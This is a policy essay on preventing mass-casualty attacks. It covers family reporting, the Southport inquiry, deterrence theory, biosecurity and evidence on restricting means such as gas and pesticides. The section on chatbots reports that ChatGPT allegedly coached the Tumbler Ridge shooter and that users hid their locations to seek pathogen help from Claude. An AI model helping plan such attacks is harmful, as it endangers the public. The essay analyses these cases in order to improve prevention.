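Relatives have sometimes identified an attacker when police work had failed. Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs over 17 years, and lived alone in a Montana cabin for most of that time. The FBI caught him in 1996 because his brother David and David's wife recognised his ideas in a manifesto published in newspapers and contacted the authorities through a lawyer. David wanted to prevent more deaths but feared the state would execute his brother.

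Interview studies in Australia and Britain by Michele Grossman, Paul Thomas and colleagues suggest that such mixed feelings are common. The researchers asked people what they would do if someone close to them became involved in violent extremism. Many said they would go to the police only as a last resort, after trying to talk the person out of it or asking relatives and community figures to help. Interviewees gave concern for the person as a reason to report and fear of what would happen to that person afterward as a reason not to. The situations were imagined, so the answers may overstate how readily people would report in real life.

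The trust that matters here is fairly specific. A mother may think that most people are honest and the courts are fair, but still say nothing about her son if she expects a report to bring him only punishment.

### The Southport attack

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old walked into a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, with a kitchen knife. He murdered three girls and injured eight other children and two adults. The Phase 1 report of the Southport Inquiry (2026), chaired by the retired judge Sir Adrian Fulford, is an unusually detailed record of who knew what before a lone attack.

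The boy himself gave one of the earliest warnings. In October 2019, when he was 13, he contacted Childline, a helpline for children, and said he wanted to kill a pupil who he believed had bullied him. Childline alerted the National Crime Agency, and local police visited his home that night. He told them he had carried a knife to school about ten times. His school expelled him, and he moved to The Acorns School, a unit for pupils who cannot attend mainstream schools. The deputy head asked him why he had taken the knife, and he replied, "to use it".

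Staff at The Acorns School saw him search for school shootings during a lesson, and he asked for a picture of a severed head. They warned the police of a possible "serious incident". On 5 December 2019 they referred him to Prevent, the British government's programme for diverting people from terrorism. Six days later he returned to his old school with a hockey stick and a knife, looking for the pupil he wanted to kill. Staff chased him, and he attacked another pupil at random with the hockey stick.

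Trained police officers review Prevent referrals and can pass a case to Channel, a panel of local agencies that arranges help such as mentoring. They found no terrorism concern in the boy's first case and closed it in January 2020, although they considered him extremely vulnerable. The Acorns School referred him again in February 2021 over Instagram posts that praised Muammar Gaddafi's regime in Libya, and a third time in April 2021 after he looked at material about an attack at London Bridge. Officers closed each of these cases in about two weeks, and none of the three referrals reached Channel.

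The officers were looking for an extremist ideology, and the Southport attacker didn't have a fixed one. *The Prevent Counter-Terrorism Strategy After Southport* compares the case with the 2021 murders in Plymouth, where officials had also decided the future attacker was not a terrorism risk because he had no clear ideological motive. The Home Office's *Prevent learning review* (2025) found that officers in the Southport case had largely followed policy but should still have sent him to Channel, and the Southport Inquiry concluded that all three referrals should have gone there. If officers can follow policy and still miss someone like him, training them to follow it more carefully will not be enough.

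His purchases attracted even less attention. In January 2022 he bought online what he needed to make a crude form of the poison ricin. None of the items required an age check. Some parcels went to a neighbour, who asked the father to correct the delivery address. In 2023 the boy ordered three machetes using other people's driving licences. His father hid the first on top of a wardrobe and took delivery of the second. The third reached the boy directly, because the seller had not arranged an age check on delivery. He later used his father's details to buy the knife for the attack.

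Police missed their best chance to stop him on 17 March 2022. His father had reported him missing, and officers found him on a bus with a knife. He told them that he had wanted to stab someone, and he mentioned making poison. The two constables who dealt with him were still on probation and knew little of his history, so they took him home. Fulford concluded that officers who knew enough of that history would have arrested him. They would probably also have searched the house and found an al-Qaeda training manual on his computer and the ricin seeds.

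After that he withdrew from almost everyone outside the family. His attendance at his last school was 0.7% over two years. In February 2024 a mental health worker reviewed his file and wrote "none" under risks to others.

On 22 July 2024, a week before the attack, he booked a taxi to his old school. His father ran outside and begged the driver not to take him. His parents then saw some of the weapons in his room, and he threatened his father with "consequences" if he stopped him again. They did not call the police that week, or on 29 July when he left the house on foot, although the inquiry found that his mother had come across empty packaging from a knife.

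Fulford concluded that the parents stayed silent to keep their son out of care or custody. On the night of 22 July, the father texted the mother that their child "needs to be protected", and imagined him dead or in prison for life. The parents had earlier called the emergency number three times in 2021 and 2022 about his violence at home, but the resulting referrals changed very little. The father also obstructed professionals. In 2020 he refused to let family support workers share information with the youth justice service, whose job, he said, was to punish his son.

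Because the boy's two parents lived with him, they had information that nobody else had, but they withheld it because they were afraid of losing him. Stronger family ties alone would not have solved this problem, and might have made it worse.

### Where the barriers failed

Fulford identified five overlapping problems:

- No organisation took responsibility for the danger the boy posed to others.
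- Agencies recorded and shared information badly.
- Professionals used his autism to excuse his behaviour, including his violence.
- Nobody properly examined or restricted what he did online.
- His parents failed to set boundaries and withheld what they knew.

Fulford stressed that it would be entirely wrong to associate autism in general with violence. He considered the lack of responsibility the most important failure, and described a "merry-go-round" of referrals, assessments and closed cases. He thought the attack would not have happened if the parents had reported what they knew in the final week, and that properly managing the risk from December 2019 onward was highly likely to have prevented it.

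Much of the social barrier worked, since a helpline, a counsellor and several teachers noticed the danger and told somebody. Later, agencies with the power to act passed the case to one another, and at the very end the family kept quiet. A more trusting neighbourhood would probably have produced a few more reports, but the authorities had already failed to act on plenty of them.

The situational barriers were weaker. He asked two retailers about buying a crossbow but never ordered one, so the law against selling crossbows to anyone under 18 may have had some effect. But he used borrowed identities to get the machetes, and he finally used an ordinary kitchen knife. Each seller saw only part of what he was buying, and the Police Foundation's *The Southport Inquiry* highlights the finding that there were too few online "tripwires" to reveal a worrying course of conduct.

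The ricin is the most important detail for catastrophic misuse. The ingredients had arrived about two and a half years before the attack, and Fulford accepted that the parents did not understand the significance of what their son had made. Most people would recognise a machete as a potential weapon, but few could tell the preparation of a poison from a harmless interest in chemistry. The leakage figures come mainly from terrorists who used guns and bombs, so they probably overstate what relatives would notice before a biological or chemical attack.

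In the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (July 2026), the government agreed with all 67 recommendations. A Prevent referral no longer needs a clear ideology, and officers need senior approval to close the case of someone referred more than once. A new taskforce is working on extreme violence without an ideology, and ministers are legislating to criminalise planning a mass casualty attack. They have also reviewed the sale of castor beans, the source of ricin, and are testing options for tighter control. The inquiry's second phase, due to report in spring 2027, will consider which single agency should be responsible for children who pose a high risk to others.

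Accepting referrals that involve no clear ideology would have helped in this case, but it also brings in many more people who will never attack anyone. Police have sifted more than 66,000 Prevent referrals since 2015, according to the Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques* (2026). Channel panels considered about 12,850 of these cases, and some 5,700 people accepted help. England's Children's Commissioner found that referrals of children had risen from under 3,000 a year in 2016 to over 4,700, and that almost three-quarters of those in 2024–25, about 3,500, involved no clear ideology. Nearly all of these children would have harmed nobody.

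The government is also discussing with the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, whether some people should have a legal duty to report a crime they know about. A duty might persuade an undecided parent to report. But parents who stay silent to keep a child out of prison fear that outcome more than a fine, and if they had waited too long, the duty would give them another reason to hide what they knew. A credible promise that an early report would bring help might do more, though the Southport parents had called for help several times and had good reason to doubt such a promise.

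### When the confidant is a chatbot

Someone who would once have confided in a friend may now confide in an AI system, and the company that runs it may then be the only witness. This happened before a mass shooting on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The German broadcaster DW reported that an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself.

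OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had banned the attacker's account about eight months before the shooting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Her chats described gun violence. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) adds that staff discussed whether to contact the Canadian police but did not do so before the attack. O'Leary (2026), a vice-president of OpenAI, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that people had then reviewed it. The reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a report. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had also used a second account.

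OpenAI made much the same mistake as the officers who closed the Southport referrals. Its staff found a user alarming, decided that her case did not meet a fixed test, and left nobody responsible for her. The ban, a situational measure, did not keep her off ChatGPT or give anyone who knew her a chance to intervene.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss a target, a method and a time before the company considers reporting them, and experts in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and referrals to local support for people in distress. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised to the town. David Eby, the premier of British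 Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

These rules are voluntary, so a company can loosen them again. In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would legally require companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly". The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reports that the bill would also create crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, thought the bill fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

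The argument intensified in September, when media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker. Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant the existing bill or a new one (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). If the reports are right, ChatGPT helped the attacker as well as being a place where she revealed herself, and a duty to report would address only half of the problem.

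An AI company's staff have some advantages over a family in spotting an attacker. They are not protecting their own child, and they could recognise a series of questions about making a poison that would mean nothing to most parents. But they know very little about a user's life. A reviewer may see only a violent remark, whereas a teacher at The Acorns School could consider it alongside the knife, the hockey stick and the boy's lack of remorse.

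ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, which makes this harder. If it had 500 million, a looser rule that flagged one more user in 10,000 each year would produce 50,000 extra police reports worldwide, about eight times the average annual number of Prevent referrals. Police would need a way to combine these reports with what schools, doctors and relatives already knew, and the British agencies failed to combine such information about one boy.

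More reporting could also reduce what people reveal. The Southport attacker told Childline that he wanted to kill someone, and that call gave the authorities their first clear warning. A teenager who expected every dark remark to reach the police might not tell anyone. A determined attacker could switch to an open-weight model on a private computer, where no company can see the conversation. Reporting by AI companies therefore depends on a capability control, because it works only while the models most useful to an attacker are available solely through monitored services.

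## Whom does the threat of punishment fail to deter?

The threat of prison did not stop the Southport attacker, though it helped keep his parents silent. Punishment deters people who would hate to be caught and think they probably will be. Many lone attackers do not fit that description, but most of the suppliers and accomplices they might depend on do.

### The standard model

Criminologists and economists usually treat deterrence as a weighing of costs against benefits. In the simplest version, a person is deterred when

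p × H > q × G

Here p is the chance that the would-be attacker is punished, H is how bad the punishment would be for them, q is the chance that the attack succeeds, and G is how much they value success. All four are the attacker's own estimates, so a police force that solves nearly every case will not deter someone who believes it solves very few.

Suppose someone values a successful attack at 100, rates the punishment at 10 on the same scale, and expects a 50% chance of being punished. The expected loss from punishment is 5. If the attack has a 1% chance of success, the expected gain is only 1, so the threat deters them. If help from an AI system raises that chance to 10%, the expected gain becomes 10 and the threat no longer deters them, even though they are no more hostile and the law has not changed. Uplift can therefore increase the number of people willing to try an attack as well as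 the number able to carry one out.

### Certainty and severity

In this formula, certainty and severity are interchangeable. Durlauf and Nagin also use their product, the expected sentence. A 50% chance of four years in prison and a 10% chance of 20 years both come to two years, so they should deter equally well.

Real offenders respond much more to certainty. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviews the research and concludes that the chance of being caught matters more than the severity of what follows. He finds five studies of imprisonment convincing:

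- In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail made people much more likely to pay overdue fines.
- California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of comparable people with one such conviction.
- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on gun homicide.
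- Young people in Florida did not offend noticeably less when they turned 18 and became liable to adult penalties.
- In a national survey, young men thought jail for car theft more likely once they reached the age of adult responsibility, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

Nagin infers that lengthening a short sentence can deter people, while lengthening a long one adds little or no deterrence. Tyler (2024) similarly ranks the certainty of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

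The penalties for mass murder are already close to the maximum in every country, so governments have little to gain by raising H, the harm the offender expects from punishment. They could still raise p, the probability of capture. But the research covers fines, car theft and ordinary violence, and it shows how people behave when they dislike being caught. Nagin makes this point about the trial with the fines, where certainty worked because it led to something unpleasant. If a person doesn't mind being punished, H is zero for them, so p × H is zero even if capture is certain.

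### Attackers who expect to die

A large minority of mass shooters kill themselves. Blair and Schweit (2014), in the FBI's *A Study of Active Shooter Incidents in the United States Between 2000 and 2013*, counted 160 incidents, nearly all with a single attacker. The attacker committed suicide in 64 of them, or 40%. Police killed others, so the share who died was higher.

These deaths are an imperfect guide to what the attackers intended. Some attackers may not have decided to die until the police arrived. Some who survived had probably expected to be shot, so we can't conclude that the other 60% were open to deterrence.

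The figures may also be a poor guide to catastrophic misuse. A gunman has to be present, whereas someone who mails a poison or releases a pathogen can be far away when people fall ill. Theodore Kaczynski went to great lengths to avoid capture during his 17 years of bombings. Bruce Ivins killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him over the anthrax letters. If he did send them, he evidently dreaded being caught and might have been deterred had he thought it likely. A larger share of biological attackers than of mass shooters may therefore want to live, though a contagious disease could eventually reach whoever released it.

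### Attackers who want to be caught, or expect not to be

For someone who wants fame, being identified is part of the reward. About a quarter of the mass shooters that Lankford and Silva studied sought fame. Anders Breivik surrendered to the police and used his trial to publicise his views, and his manifesto had described arrest as the start of a propaganda campaign. Better detective work would make an attack more attractive to such a person. Someone who wants revenge doesn't need publicity, but the desire for revenge can make G so large that no punishment outweighs G.

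Other attackers fear being caught but think they can avoid it. A biological attack may look like a natural outbreak at first, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators may take a long time to identify its source and that others may dispute their conclusion. In the anthrax case, the FBI took almost seven years to settle on Ivins. The paper recommends that the US government keep a reference library of the traces that particular laboratories leave in organisms they engineer, and develop AI tools to recognise AI-designed biological agents.

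Steph Guerra, a biosecurity researcher at the policy institute RAND, expects such tools to prevent attacks as well as solve them. Guerra (2026) argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that would-be bioterrorists will reconsider if they know an outbreak will be detected early, traced to its origin and contained. This argument is persuasive for someone like Kaczynski, who wanted to stay hidden, but much less so for people who plan to die or to claim responsibility for the attack.

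The law may also be unable to reach an attacker whose name is known. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. They may have done so only to get around restrictions on where Claude is available. To prosecute such a user, a government would still have to find out which country the person was in and then get that country's cooperation. Foreign hackers already benefit from this difficulty.

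Bostrom describes how little punishment might achieve if the means of mass destruction were widely available. He imagines a world where nuclear weapons can be made from household materials, and governments execute people on the spot for possessing the ingredients and pay informants large rewards. Many cities are destroyed anyway, even in his optimistic version. The attackers include extortionists, whom a threat might stop, but also nihilists and people who are merely curious. Harsher sentences would not reduce the 8,000 people in the earlier probability model, who are undeterrable by definition, although weaker sentences might make other people willing to attack.

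### Making the attack fail

A defender can also reduce q. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues define it as preventing an adversary from obtaining a capability or from achieving anything by using it. It can influence people who don't fear prison or death, because even they may not want to waste months on an attack that will fail. Fame seekers in particular have reason to avoid a public failure.

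Another advantage of denial over punishment is that it can work on people who aren't deterred at all. Someone who ignores the threat of prison still cannot make a weapon without a necessary material.

An attack's chance of success falls if capability controls keep the attacker from getting what the attack requires, or if resilience limits the damage afterward, but not just because a government announces that it has fallen. Guerra emphasises resilience and argues that governments have to demonstrate it publicly by responding quickly to natural outbreaks anywhere in the world. Her example is fast-track vaccine development against Ebola in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. An article in War on the Rocks adds that denial depends first on early warning, since nobody can respond to an agent they have not noticed.

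Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think neither denial nor punishment is enough to deter biological attacks, because the barriers to entry are low and the attacker may be hard to identify. They propose "deterrence by resilience", which means reducing the harm an attack can do and speeding up recovery until attacking no longer seems worthwhile. This overlaps with denial as they define it, since an attack that does little harm has not achieved its objective. The new term mainly shifts the emphasis from keeping capabilities out of people's hands to coping when they spread.

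Resilience is a weaker deterrent against someone who wants to kill than against someone who wants a strategic advantage. A government might see no point in an attack that its enemy could contain within a month, but a person who hates society might be satisfied with the thousands who died in that month. Vaccines and early warning would still save lives if that person attacked, but they might not prevent the attempt.

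### Why states and lone attackers need different treatment

RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (Guerra et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes between attackers. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the RAND team sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and life sciences nearly match those of the United States. RAND's strategy concentrates on preventing a release and covers only biological events at least about ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, which caused at least seven million reported deaths.

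The RAND team found that the attackers who are easiest to block are often the hardest to deter. A lone person with little training may be unable to proceed without outside information and materials. A state programme has its own scientists and laboratories, so controls mostly cannot stop it, but its leaders may be easier to deter because they risk losing their country. RAND therefore proposes nine overlapping defences. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) lists their four purposes as managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse, and deterrence.

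This is a strong argument against relying on punishment for lone attackers, but it is a policy analysis, not a test of how such people behave. It also doesn't settle how to classify groups that fit more than one of its categories. ScholarPeer gives ideologically driven groups as an example of attackers who are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, but it lists well-funded groups among those that controls mostly cannot block. Aum Shinrikyo was both ideological and well funded. AI could put more groups in that position by giving them expertise they would otherwise have to recruit.

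NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, agrees with RAND about states. It doubts that controls on materials or knowledge will keep biological weapons from governments with large budgets, so it concentrates on their incentives. States have generally refrained from large biological attacks, but fear of retaliation may not be the main reason. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, attributes their restraint to the weapons being unwieldy and imprecise. If AI helped to make the weapons more precise, restraint would depend more on the threat of punishment.

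The threat of punishment need not be nuclear. The European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* argues that Western governments should not use nuclear threats to deter biological weapons, because protective measures can reduce the harm from a biological attack in ways they can't for a nuclear one. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also doubt that a threat of nuclear retaliation would always be believed.

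### Profit seekers, suppliers and accomplices

Punishment should also work fairly well on people who want money. Extortionists have to survive and stay free to spend the ransom, and collecting it creates another chance of being caught. They may also prefer threatening a catastrophe to causing one, because a catastrophe would destroy the economy that gives money its value.

Suppliers are easier still to deter, because a company that sells synthetic DNA has an address, a bank account and a reputation to lose. Guerra supports legally requiring such companies to screen customers and orders and to record every sale. An inspector could use those records to discover a violation without waiting for an attack, so p could be high and even a moderate fine might be enough to deter them. The people in the trial of unpaid fines resemble these companies more than mass murderers, because the authorities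 knew who they were and what they owed.

For example, a reliable penalty might have deterred the online seller who skipped the age check on the Southport attacker's machete, though nothing suggests that one would have deterred the boy himself. A threat that deters sellers enforces a capability control, because it protects the public by keeping the weapon from the attacker.

An accomplice may be less committed than the leader of a plot and have more to lose. In a group like Aum, a member who feared prison could have withheld a necessary skill or gone to the police in return for a lighter sentence. But Aum's members faced the more immediate danger of being killed for leaving, so the police would have had to offer protection as well as threaten punishment. A lone attacker with capable AI help may not need accomplices, which would leave nobody else whom the threat of punishment could deter.

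### Can social cohesion reach the people whom punishment misses?

Cohesion can make people fear punishment more. Nagin suggests that the certainty of being caught matters so much partly because arrest brings informal consequences, such as the disapproval of family and friends and the loss of a job or social standing, which may be far worse than the legal penalty. Someone with no job, partner or friends has little to lose in these ways. Most of the isolated shooters in Lankford and Silva's study were unemployed and single, so this was probably true of many of them. Work and close relationships might give such people a reason to fear arrest, and perhaps also a reason not to want to attack.

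The best candidates for social prevention are therefore isolated people who no longer care whether they live. The threat of punishment cannot deter them, but treatment for suicidal despair might, and nobody would have to argue them out of an ideology first. The same approach may also work for some fame seekers, since many of them are isolated too.

But many of the people whom punishment fails to deter are not isolated. Members of a closed sect or a violent movement may have plenty of friends who would reward the crime with approval rather than condemn it. No domestic programme can reach attackers abroad. If 46% of Bostrom's 8,000 undeterrable people were isolated, the same share as among Lankford and Silva's shooters, a programme that won over every isolated person would still leave about 4,300 others.

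Ivins was a skilled professional with a secret grievance. He already had close social ties, so more of them might not have helped. He also had more to lose from arrest than most lone attackers, so a high chance of being identified would deter someone in his position more than it would deter a lonely teenager who expects to die.

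## Does restricting the means work when motives stay the same?

Punishment and social cohesion work by changing people's minds, but restricting the means of an act can work even when motives stay the same. The best evidence comes from suicide. After Britain replaced its poisonous household gas, suicides in England and Wales fell by a third. Terrorists seem to switch methods more readily. When American airports began screening passengers in 1973, hijackings dropped sharply, but kidnappings and assassinations rose. For catastrophic misuse, even a switch to another method would usually be an improvement, because few other methods could kill as many people.

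### Opportunity as a cause

In Clarke's theory of situational prevention, an offence is a decision someone makes in a particular setting. The person weighs the effort, risk and reward against the alternatives, including doing nothing. If the easiest method disappears, the person may not look for another, or may lose the wish to offend before finding one. Opportunity is therefore a cause of crime, because the same people with the same motives will commit more crime when it is easier.

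Clarke and Newman (2007), in *Situational Crime Prevention and the Control of Terrorism*, see no fundamental difference between crime and terrorism, because terrorists also choose rationally among their options. They recommend studying each form of attack separately to identify the exposed targets and the tools and weapons it requires. This allows precise measures, but those designed for one form of attack may have no effect on others.

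If motive alone determined the number of acts, removing one method would not change the total. Suicide is a demanding test of whether restricting the means works, because almost everyone could switch to another method.

### When household gas became safe

British homes once used gas made from coal, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. From 1958, the industry gradually replaced it with safer gas, mainly because the new gas was cheaper to make. Other countries made similar changes. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) includes the results in its review of 62 studies from 26 countries. The table gives suicides per 100,000 people before and after the change.

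| Country and period | Suicides by gas | All suicides | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | 10.4 → 1.75 | 24.15 → 16.15 | −33% |
| Switzerland, 1954 to 1965 | 3.60 → 1.72 | 22.61 → 18.56 | −18% |
| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | 4.21 → 0.21 | 9.10 → 8.16 | −10% |
| West Germany, 1963 to 1976 | 2.24 → 0.07 | 19.4 → 21.7 | +12% |
| Australia, 1960 to 1970 | 1.33 → 0.55 | 10.03 → 11.70 | +17% |
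| Japan, 1969 to 1982 | 1.12 → 0.65 | 14.55 → 17.51 | +20% |
| Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | 1.40 → 0.04 | 6.56 → 8.62 | +31% |
| Belgium, 1968–72 to 1978–81 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 15.75 → 21.07 | +34% |

In England and Wales, gas had accounted for 43% of suicides. Suicides by gas fell by 8.65 per 100,000 and total suicides fell by 8.0, so on these figures hardly anyone switched to another method. Another study in the same review found a 28% rise in suicides by other methods, so switching may have been more common.

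The total rose in five of the eight countries, but people switching from gas to other methods can't explain that rise. Gas had been a much less common method there, accounting for between 4% and 21% of suicides. In each of the five, suicides by other methods rose by at least twice as much as suicides by gas fell, and in Belgium by almost ten times as much. Even if everyone who would have used gas had switched, they would account for at most half of the increase in other methods, so something else must have been pushing suicide up. We can't tell from these figures how many people did switch.

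Scotland is harder to interpret because suicides by other methods rose there by about three-quarters as much as gas suicides fell. Clarke and Mayhew's *Crime as Opportunity* looked at Scotland and the Netherlands and concluded that the rise in other methods coincided with the gas becoming safe but was not caused by it. Lim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about restrictions on poisons in general.

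*The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that gas suicides in Britain fell in every age and sex group as the gas's carbon monoxide content fell, while suicides by other methods generally increased. Better psychiatric care or more telephone helplines should have reduced suicides by other methods too, and Kreitman thought neither could have produced this pattern.

Prosperity doesn't explain the fall in suicides either. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, point out that British unemployment rose between 1962 and 1971, while suicides fell. Suicides by methods other than gas rose and fell with unemployment (a correlation of 0.88 from 1955 to 1980). Two series that both drift upward will often correlate this strongly by chance, but there is no sign that the causes of despair were disappearing.

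The earlier arrival of coal gas had the opposite effect. *Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011) found that between 1919 and 1935, gas suicides among men in England and Wales rose from 1.1 to 8.5 per 100,000. Suicides by all other methods barely fell, from 21.0 to 20.1, so most of the gas deaths seem to have been additional. The paper's results for two later methods were less consistent. In Taiwan the overall suicide rate was already rising before the new method appeared, and among women in England and Wales it fell by 46% while the new method was spreading.

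### Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka

In the mid-1990s Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, at 47 per 100,000, and about 80% of those deaths involved pesticides. The government had begun banning the most toxic products in the 1980s, and by 2005 the number of suicides was 44% lower than in 1995. It then phased out three more pesticides between 2008 and 2011. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang et al., 2017) used police records to examine what happened next.

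Between 2011 and 2015, pesticide suicides halved, from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, and the overall suicide rate fell by 21%, from 18.3 to 14.3. Suicides by other methods rose by only 2%, but they had been falling before the bans, so this figure may understate how many people switched methods. Compared with the earlier trend, there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected in 2015 (95% confidence interval 574 to 1,389), but only 495 fewer suicides in total (191 to 828). On this comparison, substitution may have cancelled nearly half of the benefit. The proportion is uncertain because the paper gives the excess in suicides by other methods as 394 in one place and 645 in another.

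Unemployment was falling in Sri Lanka and health care was probably improving, and either could have reduced suicide. Knipe and colleagues argue that gradual improvements would not produce such an abrupt fall in suicides by one method. Farmers' total pesticide use went up and down without a matching change in suicides, and rice yields rose.

Results from elsewhere are broadly similar. *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* (Rubbo, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine newer studies of bans in Asia. Pesticide suicides fell in all nine, by 28% to 92%. Only five studies measured suicides by all methods, and four of those found a fall. In the Indian state of Kerala, pesticide suicides fell by 48% after regional bans, but the overall suicide rate rose by 3%. Only one of the nine studies had a low risk of bias throughout.

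Rubbo and colleagues explain that many people don't switch methods because a suicidal crisis often passes if they cannot act on it at once. Many people who seemed determined to die had a strong but brief wish to do so. Someone who does use another method is more likely to survive if it is less deadly, and fewer than 5% of people who harm themselves go on to die by suicide.

Restriction helped some groups more than others. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* attributes large falls in suicide among young men and older women to the earlier bans, but young women still had the highest suicide rate of any group of women. The paper suggests they may also need other kinds of help.

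### Airport screening and hijackings

Airport screening is a test case involving people who planned to use force against others. American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and airports around the world soon followed. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports that before screening, there were more than 16 hijackings worldwide every three months. The quarterly number fell almost at once by nearly 11 and stayed down.

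*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) used detailed records of 828 hijackings from before 1986 to test whether the new measures lengthened the time between attempts. After early 1973, the rate of new attempts was about 61% lower than it would otherwise have been, and about 80% lower for flights from American airports. Other changes explain part of the decline during those years. Cuba, where many hijackers wanted to go, had made hijacking a crime, which was associated with a further fall of about a third in attempts to get there. Several security measures also began within weeks of one another, so the effect of metal detectors alone is unknown.

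Dugan and colleagues concluded that the 1973 measures reduced ordinary hijackings but not terrorist ones, but their figures don't show this clearly. They estimated that terrorist hijackings fell by 47%, but with only 123 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 76% to a rise of 17%. The difference in the measures' effect on the two kinds of hijacking could easily be due to chance. Screening may have deterred terrorists nearly as well as other hijackers, or it may not have deterred them at all.

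*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how policies against one type of attack affected the others. Screening was associated with 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, but with almost 12 more hostage incidents that didn't involve aircraft and 7 more assassinations. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* describes this as one-for-one substitution, in which the type of incident changed but the number did not.

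Later reviews support the general pattern. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, summarises a Campbell Collaboration review of five studies of airport security. On average, tighter security was followed by about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each period, and the combined change was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so their results are far from independent.

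This is the best-known evidence for displacement in terrorism, but only about 15% of the hijackers in Dugan and colleagues' data were terrorists. Many of the rest wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba and are unlikely to have taken up assassination. Some of the fall in hijackings and some of the rise in other attacks may therefore involve different people. Terrorism also changed in many other ways during the 1970s, and the effects of a policy with a single starting date are hard to separate from those of other changes that began around then.

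According to Sandler, attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three after the government fortified its missions in 1976, but assassinations of diplomats and military personnel outside the missions increased. Sandler considers this a change for the worse because the new attacks did more harm than those they replaced. Public Safety Canada, however, reports that fortifying embassies doesn't appear to reduce attacks on them.

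### How often do blocked offenders switch?

For ordinary crime, displacement is less common than critics of situational prevention expected. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) examined 102 evaluations of situational measures, which included 574 checks for side effects. It found signs of displacement in 26% of the checks and of the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, in 27%. Diffusion means that crime also fell in places or at times that the measure did not cover. Where displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the reduction in crime from the measure.

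CREST's later review, *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, covers research up to March 2021 and reports higher figures. It found signs of displacement in 38 of 69 studies (55%) and diffusion of benefits in 30 of 33. The figures differ partly because CREST counted a study if it showed any form of displacement, while Guerette and Bowers counted each check separately. Researchers may also be more likely to look for diffusion when they already suspect it.

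This research is of mediocre quality. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises treating Guerette and Bowers' counts as a general guide, because many of the evaluations had weak designs and most could not compare displacement with the gain from the intervention. The research organisation 3ie gives a low confidence rating to *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), a similar review of focused policing.

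Much of this evidence is also less relevant to catastrophic misuse. Of the 38 studies in which CREST found displacement, 28 involved crime moving to another place, such as the next street. The concern with catastrophic misuse is that offenders will change method, which is called tactical displacement. CREST found signs of that in only a handful of studies, on burglary and piracy, and it names terrorism as a field where this gap matters. The reassuring averages come mostly from burglars and car thieves, so the hijacking studies deserve more weight here despite their faults.

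### When switching is an improvement

Counting incidents can mislead, because a kidnapping and a pandemic would each count as one. CREST recommends comparing the harm a measure prevents with the harm it causes. Sandler similarly sees a return on security spending if it diverts terrorists to attacks that kill fewer people.

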